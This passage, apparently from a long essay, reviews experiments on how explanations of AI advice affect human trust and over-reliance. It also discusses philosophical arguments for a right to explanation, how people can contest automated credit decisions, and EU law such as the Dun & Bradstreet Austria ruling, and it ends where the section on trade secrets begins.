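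*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right and they were wrong, but less likely to keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. These effects offset each other, and trust had no significant correlation with accuracy in cases where people had at first disagreed with the system. People who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it. Martens and colleagues call this feeling an "illusion of understanding" when the system is too complex for the user to grasp.

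### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked 120 people at a university photocopier for permission to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
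|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour, but no better than giving no reason for the large one. People may therefore respond to the mere form of a reason when little is at stake, and pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. But each percentage comes from only 15 to 25 people.

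In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues divided users of a program that recommended meals into three groups, which got real explanations, explanations with no information in them, or no explanations. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones, but with only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, had a much larger sample of 4,250 people in Germany. Each read three invented official letters, which refused a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university place. Some letters gave no reason, and some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. Others gave the general criteria, either alone or with a cause (no daycare centre on the mother's list had a free place) or a counterfactual (she might have got a place if she had considered centres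 further away). Half the participants read that the decision was automated, while the others saw an official's signature. They then rated its fairness from 1 to 7. Compared with giving no reason, the ratings rose by:

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and a cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |
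| Criteria and a counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |

The empty reason helped, but reasons about the individual case helped two to four times as much. Individual reasons also reduced the advantage of human decisions over automated ones from roughly half a point to about 0.2 points. When an official refused the university place, people rated the empty reason as fairer than the general criteria and about as fair as the individual reasons, which resembles the result of the photocopier experiment.

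Even the preference for individual reasons does not show that people can recognise a good decision. The participants could not check whether the daycare centres were full, so they would presumably have given the same ratings if the letter's reason had been false.

### Right advice and wrong advice

People over-rely on advice even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

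In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice an AI system's mistakes, using three tasks at which people and the system were about equally accurate. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations produced no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong.

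Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found the same pattern among 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and could then revise their answer. Accurate answers earned them more money. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw reasons for it, such as the patient's symptoms. The advice was right about 73% of the time. On average, the students' final answers gave the correct diagnosis the following probability:

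| GPT-4o's advice | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives somewhat different effects, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.)

Because the advice was usually right, the reasons improved the average by about 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, giving reasons would lower the average only if the advice were right less than about 44% of the time. But the reasons made wrong advice more harmful to students who had started with the correct diagnosis. These students at first gave that diagnosis 79.9%, then lowered it to 35.7% if they saw only the advice and to 21.3% if they also saw reasons.

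The reasons in that study supported a diagnosis but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of the same kind on 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary language model, which gave right and wrong answers, with or without explanations and clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less and reduced it on wrong ones. Both features made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

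Defenders of Justifiable AI hope that people will notice the flaws in an argument for a wrong decision. Kim and colleagues found some support for this: three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. But the other nine explanations contained no contradiction for people to notice.

Explanations may have opposite effects on the same person. Matschak and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with AI advice, and showed some of them which features had led to the advice. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from right answers to wrong ones. But it was also associated with more trust in the system's competence and a stronger feeling that the system was responsible for the decision, and both of these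 were associated with more such switches. The experimenters assigned the explanations at random but could not assign trust or responsibility, so these links are less certain than the effect of the explanations on perceived transparency.

### When explanations improve decisions

To find out what an explanation adds, an experiment has to compare it with the same advice unexplained. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies and made two comparisons:

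- People with AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. This would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th.
- They did better than people with AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average participant to about the 54th percentile.

The second effect was largest, at 0.28, in the studies with the highest risk of bias, and was 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. It did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples. Someone who saw only the first comparison could credit the explanations with a benefit that came almost entirely from the advice.

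Particular explanations can have larger effects even when the average effect is small. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others got help from GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

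Part of this advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues statistically adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, but that restriction also excluded cases where the advice might have mattered most.

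When the first diagnosis on a ranked list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other two formats. This may be surprising, because doctors commonly use such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. The radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

Two other experiments suggest that explanations need not increase over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice, and did not measurably reduce how often people overruled wrong advice. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. Explaining the system's general logic made them better at judging their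 own ability, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. An explanation can therefore help people judge their own ability even if they can't use it to check a particular output.

### Justifications and descriptions of how a system works

In 1995, Richard Ye and Paul Johnson had 20 auditors assess the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The auditors could see a trace of the rules it had applied, a justification of those rules, or its overall strategy. Explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. This fits the complaint that MYCIN could not justify its rules. But the experiment measured acceptance, so a justification that made every conclusion more acceptable would do well even if some conclusions were wrong.

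Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, give a better reason to prefer justifications. They argue that people need to know a system's rationale to judge whether it is legitimate, and that a description of how the system works usually omits that rationale. But we can't tell from ratings of trust whether justifications help people judge legitimacy soundly.

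*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use AI, makes a related distinction between process-based explanations, which show that people designed and ran a system properly, and outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular result. An outcome-based explanation is closer to a justification but is not always one.

### Fewer appeals against a court ruling

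Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin made a similar comparison in an experiment with 859 adults in the UK. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

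On a seven-point scale, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute the increase in trust mainly to a feeling that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. People's intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when the recommendation was explained. Even with an explanation, the average participant was more inclined to appeal than not.

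The fall in appeals could be good news. Hopeless appeals waste people's time and money, and an explanation can show them they have no case. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what members of the public want from automated decisions, one American participant said that after an explanation "you might realize that there is no reason for you to appeal". Feeling respected by a court also matters in itself. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt the court had treated them fairly trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the outcome, although a lenient outcome may also have made the treatment seem fairer.

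It could equally be a warning. Another participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." If explanations worked this way, they would make some people more likely to appeal. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* says such challenges are valuable because they correct errors and respect the dignity of the people involved. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns specifically against justifications that an agency writes afterwards to discourage appeals.

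A fall in the average can't show which of these is happening. Suppose Ana's lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that without an explanation, half of those wrongly refused and half of those rightly refused would appeal. The lender tries two letters. One shows people the record the lender used, so that they can check it. The other is courteous and describes how carefully the lender built its formula.

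| Group | Appeals with no explanation | Appeals after the letter with the record | Appeals after the courteous letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people rightly refused | 450 | 250 | 297 |
| 100 people wrongly refused | 50 | 80 | 33 |
| Everyone | 500 | 330 | 330 |

Both letters reduce the total number of appeals by the same amount. But the letter with the record leads 30 more wrongly refused people to appeal, while the courteous letter leads 17 fewer to do so.

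The court experiment gives some reason to suspect the second pattern. A general account of how an AI system works contains nothing about the participant's own case, yet it lowered appeals by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the explanation of the recommendation. It could still have lowered appeals for a good reason, if people had underestimated the AI's reliability. The press release doesn't quote the explanations, so this remains unclear.

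Participants also had nothing to lose. Someone facing a real ruling may have a lawyer, weeks to think, and a house or a job at stake. The photocopier experiment suggests that people respond differently to weak reasons when more is at stake. Most of the experiments on fairness and trust share this limitation, because they ask people to imagine a decision and rate it within minutes. Rating an intention to appeal on a seven-point scale also doesn't show whether someone would actually appeal.

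Ratings of fairness depend heavily on whether the outcome is favourable. In an experiment by Pfeuffer and others, 929 participants read about AI systems that allocated resources. The favourability of the outcome predicted their ratings of fairness and trust better than the system's transparency did. Ana might well rate an approval as fair even if the lender had granted it by mistake.

The medical experiments could detect over-reliance only because the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses. A court experiment would also need a way to know which rulings were wrong. The researchers could put a serious error into half the case files, give participants time to read them, and count the appeals in each half. They would have to identify the wrong rulings by checking the files against the law, since a participant who finds a ruling convincing might have missed the error.

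## What lets an affected person accept or contest a decision

If one of the missed payments on Ana's record belongs to somebody else, a letter from the lender won't help her unless it lets her find the mistake. She needs to see the record, and the lender has to correct it and decide again. Whether the lender owes her this is a moral question as well as a legal one, and philosophers usually discuss it by asking whether people have a right to an explanation.

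### Why the lender might owe Ana an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people do have such a right, and begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police arrest its main character, Josef K., without telling him the charge, and a year later the authorities execute him. He never learns the rules, so he can't follow them, show that he has followed them or argue for different ones. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy, and thinks people need them for three purposes:

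- **Planning.** Someone who wants a loan in two years' time has to know what the lender will count for and against her.
- **Correcting errors.** To notice that an institution has misapplied a rule, people have to know the rule.
- **Having a say.** People can object to a rule only if they know what it is and why the institution adopted it. An institution that withholds this treats them as people to whom it owes no reasons.

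Planning also depends on correcting errors, because long-term plans make little sense if an uncorrected mistake can ruin them.

Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to high-stakes decisions by institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid. These institutions can be private, so a lender may qualify where people can't reasonably do without credit. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) base a similar right on trust.

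Vredenburgh argues that job applicants need to know why an employer thinks a test result is relevant to the job. The argument draws on the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Evidence of wrongdoing alone would be easier to provide than an explanation, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have recognised possible discrimination from the same evidence.

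### Whether opaque systems can supply the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable for such purposes but doubts that there is a right to them. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The bank might use loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it tends to accompany wealth. The second policy seems less fair. If the applicant learns only that her loan history made the difference, she can't tell which policy the bank has, so she also needs to know why loan history counts.

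Taylor sees three obstacles. It may be impossible to find out reliably what made the difference in a complex system. The system may also have no reasons, in which case asking for them is like asking a cloud why it rained. Finally, the right would require far more disclosure than anyone has demanded of bank managers. She therefore suggests judging systems by their outcomes. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich, people can object without knowing how that came about.

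The first obstacle seems smaller for a single decision than for a whole system, because a program can look for changes that would have reversed the decision even if nobody understands the model. As for the second, the people who chose the penalty in Ana's formula have reasons for it, even though the formula itself has none. Taylor replies that organisations often keep such reasons secret. But a right to explanation could require organisations to disclose them, so secrecy is hardly an argument against that right. Taylor's point is stronger when a model has found a pattern by itself and nobody knows why it holds.

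Vredenburgh argues that a right to explanation would not overburden decision-makers, because they would need to provide only a general description of their rules and the reasons for them, as various laws already require. If a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, and nobody can describe its rules even roughly, she would forbid its use rather than treat its opacity as a reason to reject the right.

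Judging outcomes would help expose a lender whose network rejects people because of their surnames. It would probably not help Ana correct her record, since one misfiled payment among thousands of accurate ones leaves no pattern. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch a wrong decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a general right. Nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong, so many would have to be checked to find those few, and their rarity would matter less if each check took little effort.

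### Recourse and contestation

A person who wants a different decision can seek recourse, by changing her circumstances, or contest the decision, by showing that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that these start from opposite assumptions. When a lender refuses a loan, an applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender is right about her and tries to become someone who would repay, while an applicant who contests the refusal thinks she is already someone who would repay.

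If one of the missed payments isn't Ana's, she already qualifies for the loan and doesn't need to follow the advice to raise her income from €40,000 to €55,000.

Defenders of recourse argue that people can make long-term plans only if they know how to reverse a setback. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk grants this but objects that whoever selects the advice on how to do so gains power over the person who receives it. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would also present the loss of their child as the result of their own shortcomings. Human officials make similar demands, but parents can argue with an official.

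People may also want to know whether they should accept a decision. According to *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023), they need evidence that the decision was fair, and advice about the future is optional. The evidence consists of one counterfactual showing that a change within the person's control would have led to a better result, and another showing that a change in something irrelevant, such as gender, would not have. Ana might reasonably feel better about being refused if she learned that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment and that a different surname would have made no difference.

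But both statements describe what the formula does with the data it receives, so they would be true even if the missed payment was someone else's. They could lead Ana to accept a mistaken refusal. Whether a missed payment was within her control also depends on why she missed it.

### When a decision is incorrect

To contest a decision, a person has to show that it is incorrect, and Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways in which it can be. They assume that the decision-maker wants to know a fact it can't observe, such as whether an applicant will repay. Let y be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. The normatively correct decision is to approve her if y = 1 and refuse her if y = 0. ("Normatively" refers here only to the decision-maker's own aim, whether or not that aim is a good one.)

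Because the lender can't observe y, it has to rely on features x, such as income and missed payments. It also chooses a threshold τ, which reflects how much risk it accepts. The epistemically correct decision is

approve if P(y = 1, given x) > τ, and otherwise refuse

where x is the applicant's true data and P is the true probability. The actual decision may differ because the lender has only an estimate of P and a record of x, and either may be wrong.

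Suppose that Ana's lender wants to approve people who have more than a 60% chance of repaying, and that 5 points or more accurately indicates this. If one of her missed payments is someone else's, the position is:

| Decision | What it depends on | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would in fact repay | Nobody knows yet. |
| Epistemically correct | Whether enough people with her true income and record repay | Approval, because she has 5 points. |
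| Actual | The lender's estimate, based on its record | Refusal, because the record gives her 2 points. |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues regard normative incorrectness as the stronger ground, but a loan applicant can rarely prove it. If 55% of people with a certain record repay, refusing 100 of them is epistemically correct. It is normatively incorrect for the 55 who would repay, but none of them can show this, because repayment lies in the future. A student accused of cheating is better placed, because she either cheated or didn't, and there may be evidence of which.

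These definitions hold decision-makers to their own principles. This is useful because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own rules.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions by revealing something odd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data, and it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. This looks wrong because a larger loan should be harder to get, but they argue that it shows only that there is an error somewhere near her case.

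If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision but get different ones, one decision is wrong, but it could be the approval. To adapt another of their examples, suppose the threshold is 50% and a model refuses someone whose true chance of repaying is 20%. A counterfactual explanation shows that the model would approve a very similar person whose true chance is 26%. The refusal is correct, and the mistake is the approval. Nearly identical applications can also deserve different decisions, because any threshold separates some of them. Ana's lender, for example, refuses her at €54,999 and approves her at €55,000.

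A LIME explanation may show even less. Suppose it indicates that a higher income lowered an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, although higher incomes raise the actual chance. If LIME approximates the model well enough, some of the model's estimates must be wrong, but its decisions may all be right. For example, a model might estimate 80% for someone whose true chance is 60%, and 70% for someone whose true chance is 65%. It ranks the two applicants in the wrong order, but with a threshold of 50% it correctly approves both.

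Freiesleben and colleagues make the same argument about anchors, which are rules that almost guarantee an output. An applicant might learn that the model treats certain facts as enough for a refusal, while she believes that other facts about her are enough for an approval. Their argument seems too strong here, because if those other facts are true of her and really are enough, her refusal is wrong. Their counterexample avoids this only because the person in it doesn't meet the conditions of the rule that is supposed to conflict with the anchor. Still, the applicant doesn't need the anchor to make her argument, only the refusal and her own rule about what is enough for an approval. She would have difficulty proving that her rule has no exceptions. A high salary, for example, may not be enough for someone with large debts.

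The decision tree in the German example was also a poor model. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%. A better model might produce fewer odd results, but the logical point doesn't depend on how common they are.

### A missed payment that belongs to someone else

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that they think do warrant a reversal. The simplest is an error in the person's data. Suppose the lender confused Ana with another woman of the same name, who missed one of the two payments. With her true record, Ana has 8 − 3 = 5 points. If the formula is right, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The lender can deny this only by doubting its own formula, so it should give her the loan.

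The decision depends on Ana's whole record, though, not only the part she wants to correct. If the review also finds that her income has fallen to €35,000, she has 7 − 3 = 4 points, and the refusal stands. Some errors make no difference to the decision. If both missed payments are hers but she earns €45,000, not €40,000, she has 9 − 6 = 3 points. The lender should correct her income but has no reason to change its decision.

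Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them try a limited number of other inputs. Ana could then find out whether a correction would help before she spends weeks collecting proof.

Ordinary explanations are more useful here than one would expect from the argument about nearby errors. Applicants often know only the data they entered themselves, so Ana might not know about the second missed payment until she is told "you missed two payments." This doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, but she now knows what to check, which she wouldn't learn from a counterfactual that mentioned only her income.

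### Two equally good models that disagree

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a machine-learning model, which estimates Ana's chance of repaying at 0.58. The threshold is 0.60, so the lender refuses her. The lender's developers could have used a second model, which they trained on the same data in the same way but with a different random seed. That model is just as accurate overall and estimates her chance at 0.63.

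Such disagreement is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the lender has no reason to prefer one model, both predictions have equal support. They also prove a lower bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model decides incorrectly about any one applicant. The bound is the share of models that would approve her or the share that would refuse her, whichever is smaller. If 30 out of 100 models would approve Ana and 70 would refuse her, the chance is at least 30%, because the 70 are wrong if she should get the loan and the 30 are wrong if she shouldn't.

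The result measures how unreliable the choice of model is in Ana's case. It doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If the refusal is correct, the lender happened to use one of the 70 models that got it right. Nor does the result show in which direction the lender erred, if it erred. Models also disagree about approvals, so a lender that reversed every refusal because some models disagreed would have the same reason to reverse many of its approvals.

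Estimates of 0.58 and 0.63 should therefore not overturn the refusal automatically, but they are a good reason to review the case, because a random seed decided the outcome. Averaging the two gives 0.605, which would barely get Ana the loan. A third model at 0.57 would lower the average to about 0.593, and she would be refused again. The lender could reduce this arbitrariness by always averaging the estimates of many models. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend sampling the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, since otherwise either side could search for models that support its case. Approving everyone whom at least one model approves would in effect lower the lender's threshold.

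Ana's two models give similar estimates that fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. An applicant with estimates of 0.25 and 0.90 has a better claim to a full review, because those estimates describe very different borrowers and further information might show which is more accurate.

### A relevant fact that the model never considered

A decision can ignore something important even when the data are correct and similar models agree. A student accused of cheating might produce drafts and a version history that show she wrote the essay herself. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts about other features that would change the correct decision.

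Suppose Ana did miss both payments, but while she was in hospital, and she has since recovered. Of all people with her income and record, 55% repay. Of those who missed payments because of an illness from which they have recovered, 75% do. The refusal is correct given only the formula's inputs, but becomes incorrect once the lender knows about the illness.

The case for reversing the decision rests on the principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more features can't increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if predictions are as good as the data allow. The theorem holds at a threshold of 50%, but not at every threshold.

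Suppose a lender approves applicants who are at least 60% likely to repay. It has 200 applicants who look alike, 61% of whom would repay, so it approves them all, and 78 default. Then the lender learns a fact that divides them into two groups of 100, one with a repayment rate of 67% and the other 55%, and it refuses the second group. It now makes 33 bad loans to the first group and refuses 55 people in the second who would have repaid, for a total of 88 mistakes instead of 78.

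The lender is still better off. A 60% threshold makes sense if a default costs the lender 1.5 times as much as losing a good borrower, and its losses then fall from 117 units to 104.5. More evidence therefore helps the lender, but it can also lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

If Ana can prove that she was ill, and the lender knows that illness makes this much difference, it should reverse the refusal. But lenders will rarely have a figure like 75% for whatever an applicant brings up. Without one, Ana has to persuade someone that the fact matters, which favours people who argue well. Applicants will also mention only facts that help them. The lender could reduce both problems by asking everyone with missed payments why they missed them. If the answers predict repayment, it should add them to the formula.

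### Justifying the whole system

With all three kinds of evidence, Ana succeeds by the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only challenges of this kind, and acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds. But this restriction excludes some serious complaints. Suppose people with Ana's surname repay less often because lenders have long charged them more. A network that counts her surname against her might then be epistemically correct. Her record might be accurate, similar models might give the same result, and the lender might have overlooked nothing, but Ana could still object that her surname shouldn't count.

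Kolarova and Schmude want institutions to justify their systems to the people affected by them, and propose that a justification should be

- normative, in that it states the values and aims behind the system;
- argumentative, in that it includes several points of view;
- challengeable, in that it invites objections; and
- relational, in that it fits the relationship between the institution and the reader.

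Kolarova and Schmude illustrate this with a system that Austria's public employment service planned to use. It would have rated jobseekers' employability to help counsellors decide what support to offer them. One of their two sample justifications gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassifications can harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that, according to the institution, guided the system's development. They suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the system meets those principles in practice.

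That further sheet seems essential, because without it, a list of principles is only the institution's description of itself. Whether misclassifications harm people is also partly a factual question. A jobseeker would want to know how often the system misclassifies people and what support they lose as a result, and arguments for and against the system can't replace those figures. Kolarova and Schmude accept that justifications need factual explanations to support them, because a justification alone could satisfy readers while the system discriminated against them. They also think institutions, not individuals, should be responsible for checking that a system is legitimate, because people may otherwise click justifications away as they do cookie notices.

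Pamuk goes further and wants governments to justify their systems to the public as a whole. Most explanations concern why one person got a particular decision or how an algorithm weighs its inputs. She wants officials to defend what the system optimises, how well its developers trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Political debate would set the standards for judging these answers, because a system can obey existing law and still create new winners and losers.

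Her clearest example is from 2020, when the UK cancelled its A-level exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict students' grades. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation might have told one of these students that she needed a higher rank in her school. That explanation would have hidden the unfairness between schools.

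The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages. According to Pamuk, this let people connect the officials' choices with the results. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. The justification helped identify who was responsible, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the protests and resignations, since students could see their grades without it.

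Publishing technical information does not by itself let affected people accept or contest a decision. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county released much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. In Pamuk's view, officials never publicly defended the choices behind the tool to the families most affected.

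Pamuk's argument applies most directly to governments, which act in their citizens' name, and less directly to Ana's lender, which doesn't act in hers. But if people need credit and can't avoid lenders, then by Vredenburgh's argument Ana has a similar claim to know why the lender has the rules it does.

### An answer for the individual

Justifying the whole system could still leave Ana without an answer. She might read a public defence of the lender's formula, agree with all of it and still have another woman's missed payment on her record. Protests also work better for large groups, such as the thousands of students who had the same grievance about their grades. Ana may be the only person the lender has confused with this woman. Pamuk acknowledges that her proposal, unlike Vredenburgh's, concerns the system and not a right of individuals.

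One reply is that a public account of the general rule can help people find errors in their own cases. Vredenburgh describes an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned her entire annual income of 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year and correctly claimed benefits in the second, the program would assume that she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and might send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular incomes could show that their notices were wrong, although nobody had explained their individual cases to them.

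This worked because people knew when they had earned their money. Ana doesn't know what is on the lender's record, so publishing the formula would help her only if the lender also showed her the record. She would then need somebody with the authority to correct it.

Vredenburgh also wants people to have free access to experts who can explain decisions to them and argue on their behalf. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that accused them of "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have called a caseworker, who might have told them that they had forgotten to sign a form. An expert who deals with many people can also notice patterns that none of them could see alone. If several applicants came to the same adviser about payments that weren't theirs, the adviser would have reason to suspect that the lender was matching records by name.

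## What the law requires explanations of automated decisions to contain

If Ana's lender is in the European Union, it can't decide how much to tell her, because several laws entitle people to some account of an automated decision. Most of these laws require an explanation of what caused the decision, and hardly any require a lender to defend its standards.

| Rule | What the affected person can demand | Kind of answer |
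|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | How an automated system actually used her data to reach its result | Causal, though a contrastive answer may help |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | The AI system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | Causal |
| Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive | How the automated assessment of her creditworthiness worked and affected the decision, and a review | Causal |
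| Regulation B, under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for refusing her credit | Causal, often selected by a comparison |
| Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights | A court's reasons for its judgment | Normative |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). It began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B).

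CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more. The court ruled against it in 2019. D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that she couldn't tell from this how the score had come about. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

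D&B also seemed to have given her false information. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had been that she could not afford €10 a month.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert listed

- the data about CK that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value CK received for each factor; and
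- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. According to the Court, the right's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had denied that any such binding right existed.

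The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so its explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. If D&B made one calculation for the phone company and described another to CK, it has to explain why the results differ. The letter that cited Ana's missed payments, when the network had refused her because of her surname, would also fail, even if the reasons it gave were good.

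The Court ruled that a company cannot comply by sending only a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. Ana's formula is simple, so a lender might well comply by sending it to her with her own figures filled in, but it would not comply by sending her the weights of a neural network.

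The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. But the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used, and a counterfactual about Ana's income would leave out her missed payments. A lender that relies on counterfactuals should therefore give her at least one for each important input, or list the inputs as well. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, goes slightly further, requiring that people can understand how the system used their data.

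Ana's record contains another woman's missed payment, so the opening sentence of Article 15 matters more to her than the part about explanations. It gives people access to their data, which the Court treats as the means of checking that the data are correct. Another article of the GDPR lets people have errors corrected. Ana should therefore ask for her data as well as an explanation.

The judgment helps CK less in checking whether the explanation is true. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that she must receive enough information to verify D&B's account herself.

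It didn't require a justification either. The official guidelines it cites recommend telling people "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in the decision. A lender can meet the second option by naming income and missed payments, without arguing that a missed payment deserves a penalty of 3 points.

### Trade secrets

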